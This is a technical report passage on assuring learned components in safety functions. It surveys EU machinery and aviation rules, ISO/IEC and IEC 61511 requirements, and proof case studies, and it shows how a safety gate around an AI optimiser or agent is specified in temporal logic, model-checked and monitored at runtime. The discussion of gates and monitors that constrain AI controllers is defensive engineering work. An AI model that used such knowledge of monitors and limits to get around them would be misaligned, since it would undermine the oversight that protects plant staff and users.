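The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear which learned components the term covers. Intertek (2025), a commercial testing company, argues that it includes trained models even if they no longer learn after sale, because their complex and unpredictable behaviour evolved during training. On this reading, most machine-learning components with a safety role would need outside assessment. Intertek sells such assessments, so it has a financial interest in this reading.

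Other parts of the regulation suggest a narrower reading, which would exclude networks whose weights are fixed. The regulation requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to include hazards that are foreseeable as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, and it refers to the machine's "learning phase". Both phrases fit a machine that keeps changing better than a fixed network. But the narrow reading might not help manufacturers much at present. Under it, a fixed network that detects people near a robot would fall under Part B, as a device that detects the presence of persons. Its maker could then avoid an outside assessor only by applying harmonised standards that covered the network, and the established standards for machine control were written with conventional logic in mind.

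For machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy, the European Union sets three requirements for the control system:

- It must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year so that authorities can check compliance.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

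The limit on movement resembles a formal specification because it uses the word "never" and gives no accuracy figure or acceptable failure rate. A gate could enforce it by checking each commanded position against a map of the permitted space, and an engineer could then try to prove that the gate never passes a command outside that space. But the regulation doesn't require such a proof. It also allows that some of its objectives may be unattainable given the state of the art, in which case the manufacturer must come as close to them as possible.

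Two of the general rules resemble R3 on the vessel. One requires that nothing prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command. The other normally requires a deliberate action to restart it after any stop. But automatic machines may restart on their own if this creates no hazard, so R3 is stricter than the law would be if the vessel were a machine.

The regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules, including those a machine makes while learning, if they could lead to a hazardous situation. A learned controller can keep adapting as long as it can't alter the gate's limits. An optimiser that could raise R1's threshold from 80 to 95 bar to improve production would clearly violate the regulation.

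### ISO/IEC guidance on AI in safety functions

The laws give developers little advice on how to assess a learned safety function. The main cross-industry guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. It sets no requirements, but it is useful because it classifies AI by its role and by how well existing methods can handle it.

The role determines the usage level:

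| Usage level | Role of the AI | On the vessel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network estimates the pressure that triggers R2 |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network warns maintenance staff that the relief valve is wearing out |
| B1, B2 | Used in developing the safety system; the split again depends on automatic decisions | A language model helps write the gate's code |
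| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | The optimiser pushes the pressure up and triggers R2 more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, thanks to separation | A network forecasts next month's demand for the product |

The optimiser's place at level C is a useful reminder that a controller can affect safety even when it has a gate. If the optimiser brings the vessel to 90 bar once a week instead of once in five years, R2 becomes a high-demand function and has to meet a limit on its hourly failure rate. Retraining the optimiser could cause this without anyone changing the gate.

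The technology class depends on the methods available. Developers can handle Class I technology with existing functional-safety standards. Class II doesn't fully fit those standards, but developers can identify other methods that achieve the necessary properties. For Class III, no adequate set of methods is known.

ISO/IEC's introduction suggests that the difference comes from whether a known scientific relationship links a model's inputs to its outputs. If one does, the model can be transparent and complete enough to satisfy functional-safety requirements. A pressure estimator that fits a few coefficients of an established gas law might qualify. A deep network trained on the same readings has no such basis, and if its training data omit a rare but dangerous condition, it will be wrong under that condition. Adding more data can make this worse, because common cases come to dominate.

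ISO/IEC describe a three-stage procedure for AI that existing standards can't cover. The stages address the data, the training, and the operation of the finished model. At each stage, developers choose the properties that matter for the application and derive acceptance criteria from them. The result is closer to a structured argument based on measurements than to a proof of the whole system.

ISO/IEC also list obstacles to verification beyond missing specifications and limited test coverage. It can be impossible to separate one piece of behaviour from the rest of a trained model. The model's surroundings can also drift away from the training data. If the model keeps learning, its behaviour gradually departs from what the developers tested, so the old test results for a gate that learned in service would lose their value.

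ISO/IEC respond partly with system design alternatives for developers to consider. The system can detect when the AI component is unsuitable and switch to something else, or a supervision function can impose constraints that keep the system within safe limits, as the vessel's gate does. Developers can also use several different components to reduce the chance that all of them fail together, or design the system around a statistical evaluation of its performance. Only some of these alternatives require a conventional safeguard.

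ISO and IEC are turning this guidance into a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The series is a draft, so a buyer who cites it in a contract should name the version. It could become important because the third edition of IEC 61508 covers AI largely by reference to outside documents.

Another draft, TS 42119-3, gives more attention to formal verification. It covers verification and validation analysis of AI systems, including formal methods, simulation and evaluation. ISO/IEC 24029-2, already published in 2023, explains how to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness, for instance by showing that small changes in its inputs cannot change its output by more than a set amount. The methods it covers include solvers, abstract interpretation and model checking. For the vessel's learned estimator, engineers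 might prove that 0.1 °C of noise in the temperature reading never moves the estimate by more than 0.5 bar. That proof would be useful, but it would not show that the estimates are accurate, since an estimator that always returned 60 bar would also pass. The standard does not require anyone to do such an analysis.

### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies similar thinking to cars. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and its use is voluntary. It extends ISO 26262, which deals with faults, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that are unsafe even when nothing has broken. For example, a learned pedestrian detector may miss someone in an unusual costume while every part of it works as designed.

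The developer derives safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, then shows that the data, the trained model and the surrounding architecture meet them. The developer combines this evidence in an assurance argument, and monitoring continues after the car is on the road. Formal proof is not required, and the argument for a pedestrian detector relies mostly on data and tests. A conventional check on the planned path or braking distance can make the argument less dependent on the learned component.

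The EU's AI Act affects road vehicles indirectly. It lists them in Section B of Annex I, so carmakers follow vehicle law, and the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law.

### Aviation

Aircraft are in Section B too. When the Commission writes detailed aviation rules about AI safety components, it has to take the AI Act's technical requirements into account. The Omnibus corrected an omission by extending this duty to further articles of the EU's basic aviation law from July 2026. The duty binds the Commission and does not in itself require any evidence from an aircraft maker.

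EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has published more specific guidance. Its concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue came out in 2024, covers systems that assist people or work together with them, but not more autonomous systems. Under its objectives for what EASA calls learning assurance, applicants have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and estimate how far performance on new data could fall below performance in training. The estimate has to include a numerical bound, which is stricter than reporting a test score. Applicants can use formal methods to examine a model's stability, but they can also use other methods.

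In November 2025 EASA followed this with a rulemaking proposal on AI trustworthiness, meant to bring the AI Act's requirements into aviation. Such a proposal is not binding until EASA or the Commission adopts it.

The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the US and Europe, have been working on a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. It is meant to do for learned components roughly what DO-178C does for conventional software, with objectives for data, training and the installed model. It concentrates on models that are trained before approval and then stay fixed, so the model used in flight is the same one that was tested. As with DO-178C, it matters legally only once regulators accept it as a way to comply with their rules.

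The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance also distinguishes between AI that has finished learning and AI that learns in operation. The agency wants to begin with low-risk uses and extend its methods as it gains experience. The roadmap is a plan and contains no test that an aircraft maker could pass or fail.

Unlike all of these, ASTM F3269 doesn't depend on assessing the learned part in depth. It is a voluntary standard practice for aircraft systems that contain a complex function, such as a neural network, that developers cannot fully verify by conventional means. A safety monitor tracks the aircraft's state. If the aircraft approaches a limit, a switch transfers control from the complex function to a recovery function, which might level the wings or climb. Developers build the monitor, switch and recovery function to established assurance standards.

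On the vessel, the optimiser would be the complex function, and the gate the monitor and switch. Recovery would mean cutting off the optimiser and opening the relief valve. A developer could formally verify these conventional parts, but F3269 leaves the method open. The arrangement suits dangers such as high pressure or low altitude, which a monitor can detect without another neural network.

The table compares what each text requires or recommends as evidence, and its position in December 2026.

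| Text | Main evidence | Formal verification | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Risk management; tests against thresholds set in advance; declared accuracy | Not mentioned | Apply from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (products) |
| AI Act, Article 43 | Assessment by the provider or a notified body, depending on the system | Not mentioned | Formally applicable, but without effect until the high-risk rules apply |
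| Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Risk assessment; limits on task and movement; decision records; outside assessment of self-evolving safety components | Not required | Applies from 20 January 2027; added AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Acceptance criteria at three stages, with supervision or redundancy as options | Not required | Published; information only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements for AI in safety functions | Not settled while the text can change | Draft |
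| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Formal methods, simulation and evaluation | Included as one approach | Draft |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Assurance argument based on data, tests, architecture and monitoring | Not compulsory | Published; voluntary |
| EASA concept paper and proposal | Representative data; numerical bounds on performance with new data | One possible method | Guidance and a proposal from 2025; neither binding in itself |
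| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Objectives for data, training and the installed model | Not compulsory | Voluntary; needs regulators' acceptance to count for approval |
| FAA roadmap | None; it plans future methods | Not required | Published; not binding |
| ASTM F3269 | Conventional monitor, switch and recovery function, built to established standards | Optional for the conventional parts | Published; voluntary |

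## What do industrial users ask for before they install a gate?

Process companies ask for a detailed specification, separation from the ordinary control system, an independent assessment and a lot of testing, but seldom for mathematical proof. Their demands are easier to study than those of other industries because most of them are in one standard, IEC 61511. IEC (2026) sells the second edition, which was published in 2016 and amended in 2017. Many of its rules come from the first edition (IEC, 2003). *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (Derbyshire, 2016) explained the main changes shortly before the second edition came out.

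The standard covers safety instrumented systems, which consist of sensors, a controller that decides what to do, and the valves or motors that carry out the decision. If a plant relies on a gate for safety, the gate is part of such a system.

### A specification for the vessel

Engineers have to write a safety requirements specification before they design the system. The list of contents that Lundteigen reproduces from the 2016 edition has more than two dozen items. For the vessel's high-pressure trip, the items that matter most to a gate might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

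| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Safe state | Relief valve open, optimiser cut off |
| Trip point | 90 bar, on a transmitter that the optimiser does not use |
| Response time | Valve fully open within 2 s of the reading, including the gate's own computing time |
| Integrity and demand | SIL 2; one demand every two years |
| Spurious trips | At most one in five years |
| Reset | By an operator, at the panel; the valve stays open until then |
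| Bypass | Key switch, alarm in the control room, 8 hours at most, optimiser off |
| Detected fault | A missing or invalid reading trips the vessel |

The response time is tight because R2 leaves the gate no time to compute. According to the consultancy Kenexis, the current clause requires the function to reach the safe state within the process safety time, which is roughly how long the plant has before the hazardous event if nothing intervenes. The vessel has 2.5 s from 90 bar, and waiting for the next reading and opening the valve can take all of it. A trip point of 88 bar would add half a second but cause more trips.

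The reset rule stops the gate from repeatedly opening and closing the relief valve, which R2 alone would allow. Under the first edition, a system that has reached the safe state must stay there until someone starts a reset, unless the specification provides otherwise. This default would have prevented the repeated cycling even if nobody had noticed that R2 allowed it.

Two other entries conflict. If every invalid reading trips the vessel and the transmitter fails detectably once every four years, the plant will exceed its limit on spurious trips. Plants usually solve this by adding a second transmitter. When one fault can't disable the function, IEC allows the plant to keep running while technicians repair the faulty part, provided they finish within the repair time assumed in the reliability calculation.

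With a single transmitter, a low-demand function such as R2 can also stay in service during a repair, but only if other measures reduce the risk by at least as much as the fault-free system did. Kenexis describes the same choice under the current edition, either to repair the device while other measures compensate or to shut down. The 2003 text did not allow this choice for a function in continuous use. If R1 counts as a continuous-use function and runs on a single controller, a dangerous fault in that controller has to lead to the safe state, and detecting the fault and acting on it must together take less time than the hazardous event takes to develop.

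Bypasses switch off protection during testing or repair. The first edition required a key lock or password on each bypass switch, and a warning to the operator. According to Derbyshire, the second also requires a maximum bypass time and compensating measures, and calls for plants to keep spare parts at hand. He warns that engineers often assume an optimistic 8 hours for a repair and then leave the bypass on for much longer.

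The specification must also identify dangerous combinations of outputs. Derbyshire's example is closing two gas isolation valves at the same time. A gate that judges one command at a time could miss such a combination. At 75 bar, R1 doesn't apply, so the optimiser could close both of the vessel's outlets with two commands that each look harmless.

The limit on spurious trips covers only shutdowns, so it misses most false blocks. If R1 wrongly blocked one in a million of the optimiser's proposals, it would make about 63 false blocks a year and possibly cause no shutdowns. Operators concerned about lost production would have to add their own limit on false blocks.

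Nothing in this list has to be in a formal language. The second edition requires specifications to be clear, precise, verifiable, maintainable and feasible, which the first only recommended. A temporal-logic formula is precise, but the first edition also recommended that plant operators and maintenance staff be able to understand the software requirements. Derbyshire describes a field technician who has to get through 25 pages of project history before finding the facts about the function under test. A page of logic would not help that technician either, so a plant that wants formulas would also need to keep a plain-language version and make sure the two agree.

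### Separation from the control system

The basic process control system runs a plant from minute to minute. On the vessel, it would include the optimiser. Unless the plant also builds the control system to IEC 61511, the safety system must be independent enough that the control system cannot compromise it.

Separating the gate from the optimiser affects wiring and access rights as much as software. If both read the same pressure transmitter and it sticks at 60 bar, the optimiser may keep raising the pressure without the gate detecting it. IEC permits such sharing only after an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. The control and safety systems can exchange data, but the control system should be able to write only to selected variables in the safety system. The optimiser should not be able to change the trip point.

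A company might prefer to put the gate in an ordinary controller, which is cheaper and easier to change. The standard then limits the risk reduction factor the company can claim for the gate. A factor of 10 means the hazardous event happens one-tenth as often with the protection in place. The first edition required the factor for an ordinary controller to be below 10, and the second also allows exactly 10.

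Suppose control failures would burst the vessel once in 10 years without protection, and the company tolerates one burst in 50,000 years. Protection must then make bursts 5,000 times less frequent. A gate in an ordinary controller provides a factor of at most 10, so other protection must provide at least 500. A safety function that fails on one demand in 500 could do this, and it would be in the SIL 2 band.

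A plant can't get around the limit by stacking gates or by proving a gate's code correct. Under the second edition, it can count at most two ordinary control-system layers against one sequence of events, and only one if the control system started that sequence. To claim more than 10, the company has to build the whole controller to the standard, including its hardware, its diagnostics and the procedures for changing it. This seems reasonable, since a proof about the code doesn't cover a failed circuit board or an engineer who changes the wrong setting.

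Under a similar rule, engineers may not assume that the control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If the optimiser counts as part of that system, its supplier can't use excellent benchmark scores to justify a weaker gate.

### Languages and libraries

IEC 61511 divides programming languages by how much freedom they give the user. With a fixed program language, the user only sets parameters, such as the range of a pressure transmitter. A limited variability language lets the user combine ready-made functions, typically in diagrams that a process engineer can read. Full variability languages, such as C and Java, can express almost any program.

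IEC 61511 covers programs in the first two groups up to SIL 3. Anyone who writes a safety program in a full variability language has to follow the stricter software part of IEC 61508. The vessel's gate needs only comparisons, timers and a latch that holds the trip until reset, so its engineers could draw it as function blocks and stay within IEC 61511. Developers usually build neural networks with full variability languages, so they would have to follow the stricter rules for a learned gate, as well as work out how to specify it.

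Certified function libraries reduce the work further. A manufacturer develops and tests a function block once, an outside body certifies it, and each plant then only configures it. ABB supplies such libraries with its 800xA safety controllers, and the testing company TÜV SÜD certified the product, according to Lundteigen, whose account relies mainly on ABB's own safety manual. The certification doesn't cover how a plant connects the blocks. If the inputs of two certified blocks are swapped, the program is still wrong, so the engineers have to test the finished program.

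Users may also choose equipment based on its service record, which IEC calls prior use. Lundteigen reports that Exida, a certification company, suggests 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications as sufficient experience, which a thousand devices would take 3.4 years to collect. The second edition ties the evidence to a specific revision of the device, and after any change someone has to justify why the old evidence still holds. It would be very hard to build up such a record for a model that its maker retrains every three months.

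The first edition was more explicit about AI in one case. A plant could use a programmable controller in a SIL 2 function on the basis of prior use only if an assessment showed that the controller used no artificial intelligence.

### Assessment and change control

A team must carry out a functional safety assessment before the hazard is present, which for the vessel means before anyone pressurises it. At least one senior member must come from outside the design team. The team checks that the installed system matches the specification, that the company has trained its staff and that someone has resolved earlier findings. The team also assesses development tools, to a degree that depends on how much they could affect safety. An assessor could therefore ask about the model checker used for a proof or the simulator that produced a test score.

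The second edition also makes assessments during operation compulsory. Lundteigen suggests doing them every five years, for example. Derbyshire expected the new requirement to have a major effect on operators, since only the assessment before start-up had been mandatory until then. He adds that the UK regulator looks for evidence of that assessment when it reviews a plant before start-up.

Assessors can accept several kinds of evidence. The 2003 text defines verification as review, analysis or testing, in any combination. It mentions formal analysis only as one way to review a program, alongside inspections and walk-throughs. It also requires "proof tests", which are periodic tests of the real equipment, from sensor to valve, for hidden faults, and don't involve mathematical proof. A proof test would find the corroded relief valve that needs 3 s to open.

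The issues that retraining raises depend on where the model is. Retraining the optimiser does not modify the safety system, but IEC advises reviewing changes to the control system to see whether they alter the kind or frequency of demands on the safety system. On the vessel, a retrained optimiser that ran closer to the limit could invalidate the assumption of one demand every two years. The standard also requires plants to compare actual demand rates with the assumed ones, which gives them a second chance to notice such a change.

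Retraining a model inside the gate takes much more work. The company has to analyse the effect on safety, authorise the change and go back to the earliest stage of development that it affects. After a change to the application program, the second edition requires full validation as well as a proof test. If new weights count as such a change, which seems the natural reading, a company that retrains its model monthly would have to repeat the full validation every month.

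Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) argue in *AI and Functional safety* that AI inside a safety function needs extra stages that existing standards do not cover, including data preparation, training, monitoring for changes in the input data and deciding when to retrain. They propose retraining offline under a supervisor, preferably human, and replacing the old model only after repeating the verification on the new one. They expect AI in safety functions to be rare. BSI, the British standards body, has draft text for the next edition of IEC 61508 that would cover Class II AI only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, so buyers may soon have something more definite to cite.

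### Requirements and preferences

The standard marks its requirements with "shall", and a company that claims to conform must meet every one that applies. These include the specification, the credit limit, independent assessment and control of changes. Other demands are closer to preferences. The 2003 text encourages the use of proven software modules wherever possible. It also recommends, but does not require, a factory acceptance test, in which the buyer tries out the controller and its program before delivery. Derbyshire's wish for a short specification is also a preference, though a sensible one.

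There is little public evidence of what individual plants demand, because companies rarely publish their specifications or purchase contracts. A complete public specification for a gate around a learned optimiser is hard to find. IEC 61511 shows what a careful buyer should ask for, but not how often buyers insist on it or how many false blocks they tolerate before they switch a gate off.

### Airbus: proof instead of unit tests

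The best-documented uses of proof come from outside the process industry, and none involves a learned controller. Airbus used what it calls unit proof on some of the A380's critical software, as Moy, Ledinot, Delseny and colleagues describe in *Testing or Formal Verification* (*IEEE Software*, 2013).

A unit is a single function in the C code. Engineers write down in logic what can be assumed about the function's inputs and what the function must do. A tool called Caveat then tries to prove that the code always does this, and an engineer helps with the proofs the tool can't complete. Airbus used these proofs in place of unit tests, which check each function on selected inputs. It still tested how the functions worked together and how the software ran on the aircraft's computers, as DO-333 now requires.

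The article presents proof as a cost-effective alternative to testing at both Airbus and Dassault Aviation. Its authors include employees of both companies, and Moy worked for AdaCore, which sells verification tools. The claim is plausible, because a company under commercial pressure would be unlikely to keep using a method that cost more and found fewer errors. But independent figures for the savings are hard to find.

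### Driverless metros: proof from specification to code

Line 14 of the Paris metro opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Its supplier, Matra Transport International, developed the safety-critical software with the B method. Developers start with an abstract mathematical model of what the software must do and add detail in steps. At each step, they prove that the more detailed model still does what the previous one required. The last model is close enough to a program for a tool to translate it into code, in this case Ada.

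Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created the B method, gave figures for the project in *Formal Methods in Industry* (2006). The models ran to 115,000 lines and produced 86,000 lines of Ada. They required 27,800 proofs, and a tool completed about 92% of these automatically. People had to guide the other 2,250 or so, which took 7.1 person-months. That is little work for a metro line, but it excludes the time spent writing the models.

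Matra replaced unit tests of this software with the proofs but kept its tests of the complete system. Behm, Benoit and colleagues reported in *Météor* (1999) that neither those tests nor the first months of service revealed a bug in the proved software. This is the supplier's own account, although a serious failure on a busy metro line would have been hard to hide. The proofs also depended on the abstract model and the translator being correct.

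*Formal Proofs for the NYCT Line 7 (Flushing) Modernization Project* (Sabatier, Burdy and colleagues, 2012) describes a case in which the user demanded proof. New York City Transit had outside specialists prove safety properties of a new train-control system, such as the absence of collisions. The proofs covered the design of the whole system and the assumptions it relied on, so they could catch mistakes that a proof of the code would miss.

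### Amazon's Cedar: proof of a model, tests of the code

Cedar is an AWS language for writing rules about who may do what in a piece of software. AWS later adopted it for its AgentCore gate on agents' tool calls. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline, He and colleagues, 2024) explains how AWS checked the language.

The team wrote a simple model of Cedar in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They proved, among other properties, that the model refuses any request that no rule permits, and that a rule forbidding a request always overrides a rule permitting it. Customers run a separate program, written in Rust for speed. To check whether the program matches the model, the team compared their answers on large numbers of randomly generated inputs.

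By the team's count, the proof work found 4 bugs, all in the component that checks whether rules are well formed, and random testing found 21 more in various parts of Cedar. The team used proof alongside testing, and the model gave the tests a reliable source of correct answers, which is often the hardest thing to get when testing software. AWS measures the benefit in bugs found, and an outsider can't easily tell what the same effort would have achieved with testing alone.

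For a company that buys the agent gate, these proofs support the claim that Cedar's model evaluates rules as AWS intends, and extensive tests suggest that the real program does the same. The proofs do not show that the company's own rules are right. If an airline's rule permits a refund that its policy forbids, Cedar will apply the rule correctly and the refund will go through. Buyers of such gates have no standard like IEC 61511 that requires them to specify a response time, a limit on false blocks or what happens when the gate fails, so they have to write those requirements themselves.

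## How is a gate specified and checked in temporal logic?

Engineers write each requirement as a formula about the order and timing of events. A model checker can check a design of the gate against the formula before installation, and a runtime monitor can check events against the formula as they happen. If the formula describes a safety property, a synthesis program may be able to compute the gate from it.

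### Traces and operators

A trace is a sequence of steps, each of which lists the predicates that are true at that moment. For the vessel, one step is one pressure reading, so there are two steps a second. The engineers might use these predicates:

- high: the latest reading is above 80 bar
- over90: the latest reading is 90 bar or more
- permit: the gate passes an optimiser command
- permit_close: the gate passes a command that reduces outflow
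- open: the relief valve is fully open
- trip: the gate trips at this step
- reset: an operator resets the gate at this step
- production: the vessel is running under the optimiser

Defining "high" by the reading settles whether R1 is about the reading or the true pressure.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, combines predicates with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). It adds operators that refer to later steps. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) gives the standard definitions of all the operators below except W, a common addition. The letters φ and ψ stand for any formula.

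| Formula | Name | Holds at step i when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X φ | next | φ holds at step i + 1 |
| G φ | always | φ holds at step i and at every later step |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds at step i or at some later step |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds at some step k, where k is i or later, and φ holds at every step from i to k − 1 |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ holds, or φ holds at step i and at every later step |

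A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first step. The formula φ U ψ requires ψ to happen at some point, whereas φ W ψ also allows φ to continue forever.

LTL measures time only in steps. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits, so F≤2s φ means φ holds now or at some moment within the next 2 s. Signal temporal logic (STL) also has time limits, and its predicates can compare measured quantities, as in p < 100 for a pressure p.

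### The vessel's requirements as formulas

| | Formula | Type | Earliest sign of a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | G(high → ¬permit_close) | Safety | The gate passes a closing command with the reading above 80 bar |
| R2 | G(over90 → F≤2s open) | Safety | 2 s after a reading of 90 bar or more, the valve has not yet been fully open |
| R3 | G(trip → (¬permit W reset)) | Safety | An optimiser command passes after a trip and before a reset |
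| R4 | G(trip → F production) | Liveness | None |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a safety specification as one where every violating trace has a finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy the specification. A liveness property, by contrast, can still be satisfied after any finite beginning.

R2 is a safety property only because of its time limit. Without the limit, the valve could always open later. A 72-hour limit would also turn R4 into a safety property, but the plant would then violate it whenever the operator took longer than that to reset.

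R3 uses W because the gate can't make anyone press the reset button. With U, the formula would require a reset after every trip, and a gate that correctly blocked every command would still violate it if no operator pressed the button.

The engineers could write R2 without MTL if readings arrive exactly every 0.5 s. Two seconds is then four steps, so "open ∨ X open ∨ XX open ∨ XXX open ∨ XXXX open" can replace F≤2s open. This formula would be wrong if the sampling rate changed.

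The gap in R2, which lets the gate open and close the relief valve repeatedly, is also easy to fix in LTL. The formula G(open → (open W reset)) requires the valve, once open, to stay open until an operator resets. Alshiekh and colleagues use a similar formula for a water tank whose inlet valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Their formula requires that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that.

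Rules for tool calls often depend on earlier events. AWS's sample rule about share sales requires an approval within the previous hour. Some versions of temporal logic have an operator O, for "once", which is true if something happened earlier, so the rule can be written as G(sell → O≤1h approve). A gate can use its log to decide whether a call satisfies such a rule, without waiting for later events.

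### Model checking a small gate

A model checker searches a model of the gate and its surroundings for a trace that violates the formula. Suppose the vessel's gate has three modes. At each step it reads the pressure, updates its mode and then handles the optimiser's command.

| Mode | What the gate passes | When it changes mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Any command | To Restricted above 80 bar |
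| Restricted | Any command that does not reduce outflow | To Normal at 80 bar or below; to Tripped at 90 bar or more |
| Tripped | Nothing, and it signals the relief valve to open | To Normal when an operator resets with the reading at 80 bar or below |

The model sorts readings into three bands: 80 bar or below, between 80 and 90, and 90 or above. At each step, a reading can fall by any number of bands but rise by at most one, because the real pressure rises by at most 2 bar between readings. The optimiser may propose any command at any step, so the model doesn't have to describe the neural network. The operator may press reset at any step or never.

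To check R3, the model checker first negates it. The negation is F(trip ∧ (¬reset U (permit ∧ ¬reset))), which means that the gate trips at some point and later passes a command although nobody has pressed reset since the trip.

It then turns the negated formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a trace and checks whether it satisfies that formula. This automaton needs three states. It starts in "clear" and moves to "waiting" when the gate trips without a simultaneous reset. While it is waiting, a reset returns it to "clear", and a command that passes without a reset at the same step moves it to "violated", where it stays.

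Finally, the checker runs the gate and the automaton together and explores every combination of states they can reach. Three modes and three automaton states give nine combinations, but the design above can reach only four: Normal with clear, Restricted with clear, Tripped with waiting, and Tripped with clear, which happens when an operator presses reset too early and the gate ignores it. None of the four includes "violated", so R3 holds on every trace of the model, however long.

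Now suppose a programmer lets the gate return to Normal as soon as the reading falls to 80 bar, with or without a reset. This might look reasonable, since the pressure is back in its normal range. The checker finds this counterexample:

| Step | Reading | Reset? | Gate's mode | Command passes? | Automaton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 bar or below | No | Normal | Yes | Clear |
| 2 | Between 80 and 90 bar | No | Restricted | Yes | Clear |
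| 3 | 90 bar or above | No | Tripped | No | Waiting |
| 4 | 80 bar or below | No | Normal | Yes | Violated |

On the real vessel this would take longer, because the pressure needs at least five readings to climb from 80 to 90 bar, but the fault is still real. A tester could miss it by ending each test when the relief valve opens, or by always pressing reset afterwards.

R4 is a liveness property, so checking it takes a different kind of search. A counterexample never ends, so the checker looks for a loop. Model checkers do this with Büchi automata, which accept an infinite trace if it visits certain states infinitely often. Even the correct gate has such a loop, because it stays in Tripped forever if nobody presses reset.

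The engineers can write G(trip → F(reset ∧ ¬high)) to express the assumption that an operator eventually resets the gate after a trip. The formula needs ¬high because this gate ignores a reset when the reading is above 80 bar. A counterexample can therefore reveal an unwritten assumption as well as a design fault.

The main practical limit on model checking is what Bauer and colleagues call the state explosion problem. Checking every trace usually requires generating every state of the system, and there can be far too many to generate. The vessel's gate has few states, but modelling two independent vessels together would square the number. Engineers therefore simplify the model, for instance by replacing exact pressures with three bands.

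Gates proposed for AI systems are often small enough to check this way. *Glass Box at Orbit* (Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav, 2026) describes a gate that approves, flags or blocks the actions of an AI policy on a small satellite. It reports checking seven LTL requirements with the model checker NuSMV and the solver Z3. The satellite exists only in simulation, so the example illustrates the method but gives little evidence of how such a gate would perform in orbit.

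### Runtime monitoring with three verdicts

A runtime monitor checks the single trace that the real system produces. It needs no model, so it also works on a black box. But the record is always finite, whereas LTL formulas describe infinite traces. Bauer and colleagues deal with this by using three verdicts:

- true, if every possible continuation of the record satisfies the formula
- false, if no possible continuation satisfies it
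- unknown (they call it "inconclusive") in all other cases

Their example is a program that must not start a thread (a parallel strand of work) before initialisation finishes. The vessel's equivalent would be ¬permit U selftest, which bars optimiser commands until the gate completes a self-test. The verdict is unknown at first. It becomes false if a command passes before the self-test is complete, or true if the self-test finishes first, and then can't change.

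For R1, the monitor can return false but never true, since the gate could always pass a bad command later. The same applies to R2 and R3. A gate that works correctly might therefore run for ten years with the verdict "unknown" on all three, which means only that no violation has been detected so far.

The monitor never reaches a final verdict on R4, because production could still resume after a trip, and once it has resumed, the gate could trip again and stay tripped. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) proposes replacing the verdict with a prediction and a confidence score. The prediction is guaranteed to become correct eventually, and the confidence then grows without bound. This could help a plant manager judge whether restarts are reliable, but a gate that has to act within 2 s needs a firmer guarantee. For most plants, a separate alarm after a fixed time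 without production would be simpler.

Bauer and colleagues show that monitors can also check some properties that aren't safety properties. For example, the monitor for the version of R3 with U can't detect that a reset will never come, but it can still return false when a command passes too early.

To build a monitor, Bauer and colleagues construct one automaton for the formula and another for its negation. In each, they mark the states from which the automaton can still accept at least one infinite trace. The monitor follows both automata as events arrive. If the events so far lead to no marked state in the formula's automaton, the verdict is false, and if they lead to none in the negation's automaton, it is true. The monitor therefore gives each verdict as soon as no later events could change it.

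In the worst case, the monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but in practice monitors are usually small. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a widely used collection of specification patterns, and almost all of them had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

Another technique, formula progression, rewrites the formula after each step into what must still hold. After a trip without a reset, for example, R3 becomes "R3, and also ¬permit W reset from the next step". Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, proved this technique sound and complete for finite records under the three-verdict scheme and checked all their proofs with the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. Anyone who bases a safety argument on a monitor can therefore rely on the theory, but they still have to show that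 their program implements it.

Monitors also depend on the order in which events reach them. If the reset button and the optimiser use separate networks, the log may show a command before the reset even though the operator pressed the button first. Leucker (2025), in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, argues that specifications for concurrent systems should not depend on the order of independent events. He describes monitors that return the same verdict for every order the system allows, but their size can grow extremely fast when formulas nest "until" operators. R3 depends on the order of resets and commands, so the vessel's engineers would do better to route both through the gate and have it set their order.

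The unknown verdict matters less for language-model agents, because their sessions end. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and uses a version of LTL for finite traces. In this version, "every cancelled booking eventually gets a refund" is either true or false once the session closes, but by then it is too late to block the cancellation. The survey also finds that the guarantees from runtime monitoring of agents cover only single steps or short horizons.

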